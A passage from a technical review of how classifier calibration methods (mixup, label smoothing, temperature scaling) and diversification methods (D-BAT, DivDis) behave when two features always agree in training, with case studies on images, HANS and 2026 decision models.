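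They report much lower values for temperature scaling, 0.562 and 0.542. This is odd, since the results of Kubaty and colleagues suggest that using one temperature for all inputs changes their ranking only slightly. The comparison between mixup and the ordinary network is safer to rely on.

Mixup may help with noise because the network sees many pictures with weak or mixed evidence during training, with labels that train it to give low confidence. In the two-feature model, an equal blend of a cow and a camel is at (0, 0), where the confidence is 0.5. Noise that resembles neither sand nor grass may land near that point.

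A sharp photograph of a cow on sand, with strengths of 3 and 1, lies at (3, −1). This is as far from the centre as any training picture, and a network that uses only the ground gives it the full margin. Thulasidasan and colleagues point out that every blend lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region that contains all the straight lines between its points. In the two-feature model that region is a line segment, and (3, −1) isn't on it, so the photograph lies outside the region that the blends cover.

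They did test outside the hull by adding increasing amounts of a random pattern to test pictures. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. The ordinary network lost confidence at first, then regained it as the pictures became unrecognisable. But a random pattern over the whole picture damages every feature, while replacing the camel with a cow changes only one, which the network may not be using.

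### Features that ordinary training leaves out

The strongest argument that mixup is more than the complicated form of label smoothing it has resembled so far is a theorem about which features a network learns.

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies data in which each class has two features of its own, either of which is enough to recognise it. For example, a car might be recognisable by its wheels or its windows. Both features occur in every example of the class, so the training set is about as confounded as the cows and camels, apart from faint traces of other classes. The strengths of the two features vary from one part of a picture to another and trade off against each other. In the simplest version, one has strength β and the other 1 − β, with β anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

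They compare ordinary training with Midpoint Mixup, which always uses λ = 1/2. They count a feature as learned if the network still classifies examples correctly after the other feature is blanked out. For a two-layer convolutional network and a large number of classes, they prove that networks trained either way classify all the training examples correctly. With high probability, ordinary training learns exactly one of the two features for nearly every class, while Midpoint Mixup learns both for every class.

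Ordinary training fails to learn both features of a class. Random initialization gives one feature slightly larger weights. The network's activation function responds more than proportionally to weak inputs, so this feature also gets larger updates, and the gap widens. Once this feature is strong enough to classify the examples, the loss is nearly zero, so the updates become tiny and the other feature's weights barely change.

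Midpoint Mixup pushes the network to learn both features because a network that uses only one cannot fit the blends. Suppose the network gives the ground a weight of 10 at full strength and the animal a weight of 0. An equal blend of a camel on strong sand (β = 0.8) and a cow on weak grass (β = 0.3) then has a margin of (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 in favour of "camel", or a confidence of 0.92, although the target is 0.5. If the ground and the animal have a weight of 5 each, the two originals contribute 5 each to opposite classes and the margin is zero. The first network's error on the blends doesn't vanish however confident the network becomes, so training keeps strengthening the neglected feature.

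Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a linear classifier minimizes the mixup loss only if it gives the two features equal weight. But they note that ordinary training of a linear classifier on such data doesn't naturally neglect either feature. This agrees with the example of the vivid and faint grounds, where the classifier used both features under each of the three losses. Mixup's advantage appears when the network is nonlinear and the race between features can start.

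Their experiments use the full pictures of three standard data sets. To every training image they attached a second image, as extra colour channels, from a different class that stayed the same throughout. Every cat might come with some ship, for example, and the ship would then identify the class as well as the cat does. They scaled the first image by a random number γ and the second by 1 − γ, which reproduces the trade-off in the theory. At test time the extra channels were blank. These are the error rates of an 18-layer network, averaged over five runs:

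| Data set | Ordinary training | Midpoint Mixup | Mixup with uniform λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.55% | 14.84% | 9.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.77% | 22.29% | 18.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.28% | 53.61% | 53.42% |

Mixup also raises accuracy on ordinary data, but only by about one percentage point in the CIFAR experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues. The much larger gains of 9 and 16 points suggest that the mixup networks learned more about the original images. The theorem covers only λ = 1/2, but uniform λ worked best in all three experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues had expected other reasonable choices of λ to lead to near-equal use of the features as well.

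The random scaling may explain part of the result. When the researchers replaced the attached images with synthetic patterns, or added the second image to the first instead of keeping it in separate channels, test errors rose nearly to the level of guessing, which was too high for a useful comparison of the methods. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that mixup helps a model learn the other feature when the shortcut is that easy.

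*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for rare features. In its data, most examples of a class show a common feature and a few show a rare one, as when most cows are brown and a few are black. Ordinary training learns the common feature but memorises the noise in the rare examples, so the model misclassifies new examples with the rare feature. Mixup blends rare examples with common ones, which ties the updates for the two features together, so the model learns both. The benefit comes mostly early in training, and switching mixup off partway gave results as good as or better than using it throughout.

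The rare examples in this training set lack the common feature but still have labels, so the set is not confounded. They are like a few photographs of cows with no visible ground. Such photographs don't show how a cow on sand should be labeled, but training on them encourages the network to learn the animal's features, and mixup could make better use of them than ordinary training does.

### From two features to doubt about a cow on sand

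If mixup leads a network to use the animal as well as the ground, r falls, and confidence on a cow on sand falls with it. This would be a genuine response to the conflict, since confidence on agreement inputs need not change. How large it is depends on r and on the size of the agreement margin. The table compares an agreement margin of 10, typical of the overconfident network in the temperature example, with mixup's 3.54:

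| r | Confidence on a cow on sand, agreement margin 10 | Confidence on a cow on sand, agreement margin 3.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A moderate fall in r is barely visible when the margins are large. Mixup limits the margins, which makes the same fall visible.

The theorem doesn't determine how far r falls. A network that gets 9 from the ground and 1 from the animal still has an r of 0.8. By Chidambaram and colleagues' definition, it has learned both features, because either alone gives the right answer. In their proof, the weaker feature catches up, which suggests a lower r, but the definition alone rules out only r = 1.

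Their experiment does not measure it either. Blank channels remove the shortcut without contradicting the original image, and the published results are error rates, not confidences. To test concept ambiguity, the experiment could instead fill the extra channels with an image from the wrong partner class and compare confidence on these inputs with confidence on correctly matched pairs. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured the confidence of mixup-trained models on conflict inputs after training on perfectly correlated features.

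The wider problem is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn only the simplest features that fit the labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this bias has no known generic solution, so there is little reason to assume that mixup solves it. The paper proposes removing the dominant directions from the training updates so that the network has to learn something else, a method that does not involve blending examples.

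Mixup could also raise r on some data. In the theorem about Midpoint Mixup, the two features of a class are equally easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies data where the true rule, whether two numbers have the same sign, is harder to learn than the shortcut. Its theorem concerns ordinary training, but suppose we applied mixup to such data. The midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both from one class, is (0, 0). So is the midpoint of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both from the other class. Mixup gives this same point two different labels, while a shortcut that equals the label keeps its full value in both blends.

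Bouniot and colleagues show this kind of loss on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents, where a straight line between two points of one crescent can pass through the other. Mixup gave worse accuracy and less sensible confidence there than ordinary training. If recognizing the animal were like separating the crescents, and recognizing the ground were simpler, blending would make the animal harder to learn and leave the network more dependent on the ground.

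## Image classifiers trained where two features always agree

Several research groups have built image datasets in which two features always agree during training but disagree in the test images. These experiments resemble the cow-on-sand example more closely than tests on blurred or novel pictures do, although most report accuracy rather than confidence.

### Ordinary training follows the easier feature

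Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues made three such training sets from standard collections of small pictures in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). In their version of Colored MNIST, each of the ten handwritten digits has its own colour. For example, all the 1s are pink and all the 5s are orange. The other two sets join a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of an object, which is a coat or a dress in one set and a car or a truck in the other. In training, each digit always appears with the same kind of object.

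In the test, the label follows the harder feature (the shape of the digit, the garment or the vehicle), and the easier one is random. The table compares ordinary training with D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini and colleagues propose:

| Training set | Accuracy by guessing | Ordinary training | D-BAT, better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10% | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit and garment | 50% | 52.9% | 94.8% |
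| Digit and vehicle | 50% | 50.0% | 73.3% |

A network that used only the easier feature would be as accurate as guessing, because a random colour matches the digit one time in ten and a random 0 or 1 matches the garment half the time. The ordinary networks are close to that accuracy. Assuming they are right on every test picture where the features agree, they follow the harder feature on only about 3 per cent of the conflict inputs in Colored MNIST, 6 per cent in the garment set and none in the vehicle set.

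These accuracies show which feature determines the prediction when the two conflict, but not by what margin. In the two-feature model, a classifier that favours the ground gets every cow on sand "wrong" whether the reliance ratio r is 0.05 or 1. With an agreement margin of 10, its confidence on the cow on sand is 0.62 when r is 0.05 and 0.99995 when r is 1. Real pictures vary, so if r were close to zero, the harder feature should determine the prediction fairly often. In the ordinary networks it almost never does, which suggests that r is well above zero. The accuracies don't establish whether r is 0.3 or 1, and the confidence on conflict inputs could be anywhere in a wide range.

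Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias. They illustrate this with two classes of points on a plane that can be separated by either one vertical line or several horizontal lines. Ordinary training finds only the vertical line, even though both solutions fit the labels perfectly.

The bias arises only when one feature is easier than the other. Lee and colleagues independently trained networks on a three-dimensional toy problem with equally useful inputs, and the networks relied on a roughly equal mix of all three. Here r is near zero, and an ordinary classifier would already be unsure about a conflict input.

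Which feature is easy to learn also depends on the network. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and treated this as the true labelling. They added two rival labellings of the same pictures, one that a fully connected network tends to learn and one that an 18-layer convolutional network tends to learn. For training, they kept only the pictures on which all three labellings agree. The two networks therefore tend to learn different wrong concepts from identical data. Predicting how a classifier will label a cow on sand requires knowing its architecture as well as its training set.

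### A second model that has to disagree

D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training, uses unlabelled pictures as well as the labelled ones. It trains a first model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled pictures. For two classes, the penalty on one picture is

A = −ln( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

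where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "camel". Suppose the first model gives 0.98 to a cow on sand. If the second model also gives 0.98, the penalty is 3.24. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.02 it is only 0.04. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the class that one of the models predicts as the first class and lumps the rest together.

The two-feature model shows why this can work where a change of loss cannot. With strengths of 3 for the ground and 1 for the animal, a labelled camel on sand pulls the second model's weights in the direction (3, 1). An unlabelled cow on sand, which the first model classifies as a camel, pulls them in the direction (−3, 1). If there are equally many of both and the penalty has a weight of 1, the two pulls are almost equal at the start (0.50 and 0.48). Their effects on the ground weight nearly cancel, while the animal weight grows.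 In this model, the four calibration techniques keep the weights on the line through (3, 1), because every training picture pulls them along that line.

With both models available, the average of their outputs works as a confidence score, since it is 0.5 for a cow on sand and still 0.98 for a camel on sand. The low score for the cow comes from the two models disagreeing, and they disagree whether the labellers meant the ground or the animal.

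Pagliardini and colleagues prove a small theorem about this. Let C and S be two features with values 0 or 1, both equal to the label in every training example, and let the first model output C. If the unlabelled data cover the combinations missing from training, the second model ends up outputting S. The main argument has two cases. When C and S are equal, the training labels require the second model to output their shared value. When they differ, the second model has to disagree with the first, so it outputs S.

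With only four possible inputs, the second model has no other way to disagree. Photographs offer many other ways, so the accuracies in the table are better evidence that D-BAT finds the intended feature. However, the D-BAT column gives the better of two models, chosen by accuracy on validation data, and confounded validation data could not be used to distinguish them. Pagliardini and colleagues also report no results for the combined pair on these three sets. But the first model is an ordinary one, so if the better model is the second, subtracting the columns gives a lower limit on how often the two disagree. That limit is 78 per cent of the test pictures in Colored MNIST, 42 per cent in the garment set and 23 per cent in the vehicle set. In the last two sets only about half of the test pictures are conflict inputs, so the signal looks strong for garments and uncertain for vehicles.

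They do report confidence for a different task. They trained groups of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used pictures from the other five as the unlabelled data, and tested on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They compared D-BAT with a deep ensemble, which averages independently trained networks, and with MC-dropout, which averages 20 predictions from one network, randomly switching off some of its units for each. Both often gave the predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the five familiar classes was similar, at 92 per cent for the deep ensemble, 91.2 for D-BAT and 90.4 for MC-dropout.

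Every test picture in those histograms is novel, like the tractor and unlike the cow on sand. The histograms also leave out the familiar classes, so a general drop in confidence could explain part of the difference.

### Several heads on one network

Lee and colleagues developed a similar method, DivDis, at about the same time. It trains one network with shared inner layers and several output layers, or heads, each a separate classifier. All the heads learn the training labels together.

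The set of functions that fit the training distribution is far too large to explore, so Lee and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they assign the same labels to a collection of unlabelled pictures. With n pictures and two classes, at most 2ⁿ distinct functions remain, and the heads only have to be diverse within that set.

To make the heads spread out, DivDis reduces the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads:

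I = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which one head predicts a and the other predicts b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. Suppose the unlabelled pictures are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by the ground, their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one head classifies by the ground and the other by the animal, all four pairs of predictions are equally common, and the mutual information is zero.

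Lee and colleagues chose this measure because two heads can disagree while using the same feature. For example, a head might always give the opposite answer to the ground-based head. Its mutual information with that head is again 0.69, so DivDis penalises it as much as an exact copy. A further term keeps each head from predicting the same class for every picture.

On a two-dimensional task with two ambiguous quadrants, two heads at first learn similar boundaries. Later in training the boundaries diverge, and each head ends up relying on a different coordinate while still fitting the labels.

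The second stage chooses between the heads. DivDis sorts the unlabelled pictures by the total distance between the heads' predictions, and a person then labels the few at the top. The ranking uses disagreement directly as a signal of ambiguity. Labelling random pictures also works but wastes effort on those about which all the heads agree. Lee and colleagues found that DivDis did better with four labels than two methods that retrain or adjust an ordinary network did with 128. Sometimes a person can choose a head without any conflict input. On the joined digits and vehicles, a map of the regions that influence each head showed that, in a picture from the training set, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Someone who knows what the labels mean can use this map to choose the right head.

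The harder test used a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks and 82.4 per cent for DivDis. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its result only to 36.0 per cent. Both networks had evidently learned to rely on the background, despite their different random starting points.

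### What the unlabelled pictures have to contain

Both methods get their extra information from the unlabelled pictures, which show which combinations of features occur outside the training set but not which concept is right. If the unlabelled pictures are as confounded as the labelled ones, they provide no such information, so both methods depend heavily on the share of conflict inputs among them.

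HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, has labelled pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the face and the word disagree. The proportion of unlabelled pictures with this mismatch, called the mix rate, is the benchmark's main variable. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without any information about the mix rate.

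The score is an average over the four combinations of face and word. Even if both classifiers rely on the word, the score is 0.75, because one is always right and the other is right half the time. DivDis does best at mix rates of around 50 per cent. Aligned AI designed its method for lower rates, and it scored about 0.92 at 10 per cent. Low rates are more useful to test because a deployed system may meet conflict inputs only occasionally.

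DivDis works best with an even mix of ordinary and conflict inputs because it minimises the mutual information between its heads. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, a head for the face and a head for the word give the same answer on nine pictures out of ten, and their mutual information is 0.37. They can lower it only by also disagreeing on some ordinary pictures, which conflicts with the training labels. D-BAT instead works best when all the unlabelled pictures are conflict inputs, because it penalises agreement on every one.

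Benoit and colleagues proved this for a two-dimensional task, using a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other. When the unlabelled data contains only conflict inputs, D-BAT recovers the intended concept, while DivDis learns a boundary halfway between the two concepts. With an even mix, DivDis succeeds and the second D-BAT model becomes the exact opposite of the first. They found the same pattern on joined digits and vehicles, where accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower when the mix was not the best one. Changing the weight of the penalty or training more models did not make up for the loss in accuracy.

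The unlabelled pictures need not strictly be conflict inputs. In a second version of their experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues joined the digits to garments other than coats and dresses, or to animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. The D-BAT model still reached 89.0 per cent on the garment task, but only 58.0 per cent on the vehicle task, down from 73.3 per cent with unlabelled pictures like those in the test.

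They also warn that badly chosen unlabelled pictures can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose these pictures all come from another camera and have a slight blue tint. The second model can then classify untinted pictures by the ground and reverse its answer whenever it detects the tint. It fits the labels and disagrees with the first model as required, without having learned anything about animals. The pair would then be unsure about tinted pictures but agree confidently about a cow on sand photographed with the original camera.

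Disagreement alone does not lead to a useful concept either. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any n two-class inputs, there are 2n − 1 classifiers that do no better than guessing, any two of which agree on at most half of the inputs. D-BAT and DivDis succeed with only two models because the networks already tend to learn features that people find meaningful, so the choice of network matters. On Waterbirds without exceptions and on a set of household objects, the best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its rank. The second-best network reached 57.1 per cent on Waterbirds with D-BAT, whether D-BAT used two, three, four or five models.

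The experiment with the two rival labellings of CIFAR-10 combines both problems. When the unlabelled pictures always contradicted the concept that the fully connected network tends to learn, D-BAT reached 89.2 per cent with that network and 56.7 per cent with the convolutional one. When they contradicted the other concept, it reached 55.4 per cent with the fully connected network and 77.0 per cent with the convolutional one. An engineer would have to know which shortcut the network will learn in order to collect the right pictures.

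### Confidence measured separately on conflict groups

The experiments described so far measure which feature a model uses. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues measured ordinary networks' confidence on the conflict inputs themselves. They divided five data sets into groups by label and shortcut, rejected the least confident predictions and tracked each group's accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five. On CelebA, where the task is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose. On Waterbirds, toxic comments and chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a language-inference data set, rejecting half of all predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, but raised the second-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent.

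In every data set, the worst group contained a disproportionate number of confident errors. To measure this disparity, Jones and colleagues compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. The worst groups did worse under the real networks. Results were similar with MC-dropout, which averages over random versions of one network, so it did not reveal the shortcut either.

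These results also hold for temperature scaling, although Jones and colleagues did not test it. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how the inputs rank by confidence, so each group's accuracy at any coverage would stay the same on the four two-class data sets.

The Waterbirds data are not fully confounded, however. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives the counts: 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, against 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. In one training picture in twenty, therefore, the bird and background conflict, and the label follows the bird. Training without such examples would do even less to make a network unsure about them. Jones and colleagues also found that rejection helped every group when they used a training method that evens out accuracy across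 the groups, but that method requires knowing which training pictures are the exceptions.

The evidence on mixup and focal loss is only indirect. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1 per cent with ordinary training, 77.5 per cent with mixup and 71.6 per cent with focal loss. On CelebA the three results were within one point of each other. The gain from mixup on Waterbirds fits the idea that blending images helps a network learn a neglected feature, though the result for ordinary training varied by almost five points between runs. Yang and colleagues report calibration as a single ECE across each data set, which can hide even severe overconfidence in a group that makes up a few per cent of the images.

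*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty to find the exceptions in a training set. It estimates how uncertain an ordinary trained network is about each example, then gives the uncertain ones more weight in a second round of training. On a two-class Colored MNIST where colour matched the label in 90 per cent of the training pictures, accuracy in one of the conflict groups rose from 3.74 to 84.58 per cent. The 3.74 per cent again shows an ordinary network following colour almost every time. The method depends on the 10 per cent of training pictures whose colour contradicts their label, and a confounded set has none.

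### The missing experiment

A short search found no study that trained image classifiers with label smoothing, focal loss or mixup on perfectly correlated features and reported their confidence on inputs where those features conflict. The experiment would be easy to run, since the images that join digits and garments already exist and small networks can learn them.

A researcher would train the same network separately with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, on pictures where the digit always matches the garment. They would choose temperatures and other settings using held-out pictures of the same kind, because an engineer who doesn't know about the ambiguity has no others. For comparison, they would train a D-BAT pair with suitable unlabelled pictures, which should signal the ambiguity. The test set would contain equal numbers of matching and mismatched digit-garment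 combinations, plus digits joined to unfamiliar garments, to separate a response to conflict from a response to novelty.

For each network, the researcher would report the share of mismatched pairs that follow the digit, the average confidence on matching and mismatched pairs, the reliance ratio, and the AUROC between the two kinds of pair. If label smoothing lowers confidence on both kinds but leaves the AUROC the same as under ordinary training, it has only softened the predictions. A clearly higher AUROC across many random starts would count against the claim that these techniques add no information about ambiguous inputs. Mixup is the most likely to produce such an increase, given the theorem on Midpoint Mixup and the results with blank channels.

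ECE on the mismatched pairs would have to be computed twice, once with the digit as the correct answer and once with the garment. A network that always predicts the digit's class with a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.03 if the digit is correct and 0.97 if the garment is.

The researcher could then repeat the training with 1 and 5 per cent of mismatched pairs, labelled by the garment. Focal loss and margin control both depend on such exceptions, and the comparison would show how many it takes before confidence on the remaining conflict inputs changes.

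## Language-model classifiers: calibrated scores and shortcut rules

Text classifiers can also use shortcuts. A film review that contains "awesome" is usually positive, so a classifier can label most reviews correctly by looking for such words. These correlations occur naturally, but they are rarely perfect because of sarcasm and other exceptions. The evidence from language models is therefore less controlled than the experiments with joined digits and garments, but more of it concerns confidence.

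### Word cues and a low calibration error

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight text-classification tasks and asked whether the better-calibrated models relied less on shortcuts.

They combined two measures to identify shortcuts. Integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by adding up the model's gradients as the input changes from blank to the full text. For each text, they kept the three words that contributed most. Local mutual information measures how strongly a word w is tied to a label y across the data set:

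LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Local mutual information (LMI) between a word and a label is high when the word is frequent and much more common under that label than overall. A prediction counts as shortcut-cued if its most important words are among the 5 per cent with the highest LMI for the predicted label.

On AG News, where the task is to classify news articles by topic, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, and 92 to 97 per cent of their predictions were shortcut-cued. Bihani and Rayz conclude that a low ECE does not show that a model's decision rules are reliable. The two-feature model supports this, because the ECE on agreement inputs does not depend on which feature the classifier uses.

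But the 92 to 97 per cent doesn't measure how often the models used a bad rule. In "This is awesome!", both the exclamation mark and "awesome" count as shortcuts, although any reader would rely on "awesome" too. Bihani and Rayz accept that words such as "President" and "Minister" can be genuine evidence that an article is world news. A classifier that relied only on genuine evidence might therefore still score high on this measure.

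Articles whose wording suggests one topic but whose content belongs to another would be more informative. In one of the paper's examples, a report that the United States wanted better ties with oil-rich Venezuela was labelled "World", but the model predicted "Business". The paper doesn't give the model's confidence in such errors.

They also claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results only weakly support this. In hate-speech detection, about 95 per cent of predictions were shortcut-cued with both BERT and DeBERTa, yet BERT had the lowest ECE of the five models (0.36) and DeBERTa the highest (0.48). In classifying questions by type, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions (97 per cent) and by far the highest ECE (0.39). On SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, models with 84 to 89 per cent shortcut-cued predictions had ECEs of 0.44 to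 0.47.

The SST-2 calibration errors are suspiciously large. The published ratios imply F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.90 to 0.95. An overconfident classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time can't have an ECE above 0.05, and an underconfident one could reach 0.45 only if nearly all its confidences were close to 0.5. More likely, the calculation used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for every review. A correct and certain "negative" would then have a confidence near 0 and an accuracy near 1. With half of the reviews negative, the ECE would be close to 0.5.

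This would also explain why the ECE was at least 0.11 in all 20 results on two-class tasks and at most 0.11 in 19 of the 20 results on tasks with more classes. If so, comparisons of calibration between the two kinds of task are meaningless. The AG News result would still hold, since that task has four classes. But Bihani and Rayz did not vary temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss or mixup, so their study can't show how these techniques affect a model that relies on word cues.

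### Sentence pairs with overlapping words

HANS, the test on which focal loss replaced one of BERT's biases with another, separates word cues from meaning more cleanly. Besides the rule that a sentence follows from another if all its words occur there, HANS is built around two special cases of it:

- Subsequence: the second sentence follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first. This wrongly derives "The judge slept" from "The lawyer near the judge slept".
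- Constituent: it follows if it is a complete clause within the first. This wrongly derives "The cook left" from "If the cook left, the waiter sang".

A classifier that relies on overlap answers "follows" for every pair, so it is right on the half of the pairs that are agreement inputs and wrong on the rest, the conflict inputs.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) used HANS to test decision models, a kind of language model. TypeSafe AI introduced them in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A program sends a decision model some text and a question with a fixed set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. The program can then act on these probabilities, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a person. Delaunay's audit and the other 2026 studies of language models cited here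 appear to be unreviewed preprints.

Delaunay tested five decision models with openly available weights, all built on the Qwen3.5 language model. He also tested Gemma4-8B, an ordinary text-generating model, by reading the probabilities of its first output token. The test data were 300 ordinary sentence pairs from a collection called e-SNLI and 300 HANS pairs, half of them conflict inputs. (The largest model got 150 pairs from each.) e-SNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), and for HANS Delaunay added the last two probabilities together to give "does not follow". The number in most of the model names is the number of parameters in billions:

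| Model | Accuracy on HANS | ECE on e-SNLI, before and after scaling | ECE on HANS, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 66.3% | 0.037, 0.022 | 0.213, 0.042 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3% | 0.029, 0.031 | 0.030, 0.029 |
| Nimble-9B | 89.3% | 0.024, 0.013 | 0.087, 0.034 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 92.3% | 0.069, 0.014 | 0.075, 0.017 |
| Clef-27B | 94.0% | 0.049, 0.031 | 0.032, 0.032 |
| Gemma4-8B | 81.0% | 0.286, 0.053 | 0.144, 0.048 |

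Before scaling, the smallest model was well calibrated on ordinary pairs but badly overconfident on HANS, where its average confidence was 0.876. Its errors were mostly on the conflict inputs, especially those built on the subsequence and constituent rules. If it answered all the agreement inputs correctly, it was right on only about a third of the conflict inputs. In a separate yes-or-no version of the question, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.77, although "yes" was correct for only half of the pairs.

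The larger decision models did much better, with accuracies of 89 to 94 per cent and an ECE below 0.09 even without scaling. This shows that confidence can be reliable on a test full of conflict inputs if a model has learned to use meaning, but not that calibration caused that learning. The models' varied training text may have contained enough exceptions to rule out the overlap rules, or it may have contained HANS itself, which has been public since 2019.

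### Temperatures fitted on the conflict inputs

Temperature scaling reduced the smallest model's ECE on HANS from 0.213 to 0.042. This result depends on which data Delaunay used to fit the temperature, so it may not show that the technique corrected a shortcut.

He says the temperatures were five-fold cross-fitted, which normally means dividing the data into five parts and scaling each part with a temperature fitted on the other four. He doesn't say whether the parts came from one data set or from all of them, but the results suggest that he fitted each data set separately. Clef-27B classified all 150 invented emergency-room notes correctly, and scaling reduced its ECE on them from 0.091 to 0.000, which requires a confidence of almost exactly 1 on every note. A temperature low enough to do that would also push its confidence on HANS close to 1. Its accuracy on HANS was 94 per cent, so its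 ECE there would then be about 0.06, but the reported value is 0.032.

The improvement on HANS therefore almost certainly relied on labelled HANS pairs, about half of which are conflict inputs. An engineer with such pairs would already know about the shortcut and could train on those pairs.

An engineer who had only ordinary pairs would fit a different temperature. On e-SNLI, the smallest model's average confidence was 0.848 and its accuracy was 0.863, so it was slightly underconfident. A temperature that corrected this would be slightly below 1 and would raise the model's confidence on HANS, which was already 21 points too high. Delaunay has published the models' predictions, so anyone could test this by fitting a temperature on e-SNLI and applying it to HANS.

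A rough calculation shows how far apart the two temperatures are. If the smallest model had a confidence of 0.876 on every HANS pair, a temperature of about 2.9 would lower it to match the accuracy of 0.663. The same temperature would lower a typical e-SNLI confidence from 0.848 to between 0.53 and 0.64, depending on how the other two labels split the remaining probability.

Scaling also leaves the ranking of the HANS pairs unchanged. The smallest model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.843 on e-SNLI and 0.677 on HANS. The HANS value is still better than chance, so the model probably uses some information about meaning.

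Decision models also return a separate number called "confidence", which might seem to offer another way to rank the answers. Delaunay found that in the four smaller models it is an exact function of the option probabilities:

c = 1 − H(p) / ln K

Here H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities and K is the number of options. If the probabilities are 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, c is only 0.632. On HANS, c ranked the smallest model's errors even less well, with an AUROC of 0.589. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label may be part of the reason. A model that gives 0.5 to each of them puts all its probability on the second sentence not following, but its c is only 0.37.

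### A missing line in a support ticket

In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) test a different kind of ambiguity, in which the question lacks a necessary fact. They generated customer-support tickets with a computer program and asked models to give each one a priority from 0 to 4. Under the rule given in the question, a ticket starts with 0, 1 or 2 points for urgency, and gets one more if the customer is angry and another if the customer's tier is gold or enterprise.

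In one ticket, an angry enterprise customer wants to change the email address on an account. The request gets one point for urgency, one for anger and one for the customer's tier, so its priority is 3. Sharma and colleagues then removed the line that gives the tier. The priority could now be 2 or 3, and they expected a calibrated model to split its probability between the two levels.

When the tier was missing, Jev, which TypeSafe AI hosts, gave the priority level it rated most likely an average probability of 0.89. On complete tickets, it chose the correct priority about 87 per cent of the time and was underconfident, so its average confidence there was probably no higher than 0.89. Removing the tier line, which decided the priority, seems to have had little effect on its confidence.

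Sharma and colleagues contrast this with three smaller models, the Kev family, which they report split their probability, with values of 0.28 to 0.51. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the Kev models would have had low confidence with or without the tier. They were right on only 28 to 57 per cent of complete tickets and were underconfident there too. If 0.28 is the average for the top level, as 0.89 is for Jev, at least 0.44 must have gone to levels other than the top two, which means that model was unsure about the priority in general.

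Jev's answer may also be defensible, because the rule adds a point if the tier is gold or enterprise, and someone might reasonably add nothing when the ticket mentions no tier. Even if both levels remain possible, splitting evenly between them means assuming that about half the customers belong to those tiers.

Temperature scaling would make Jev's response worse. On complete tickets, the best temperature was 0.66, because the model was underconfident on them. If Jev gives 0.89 to one level and 0.11 to the other, this temperature raises the 0.89 to 0.96.

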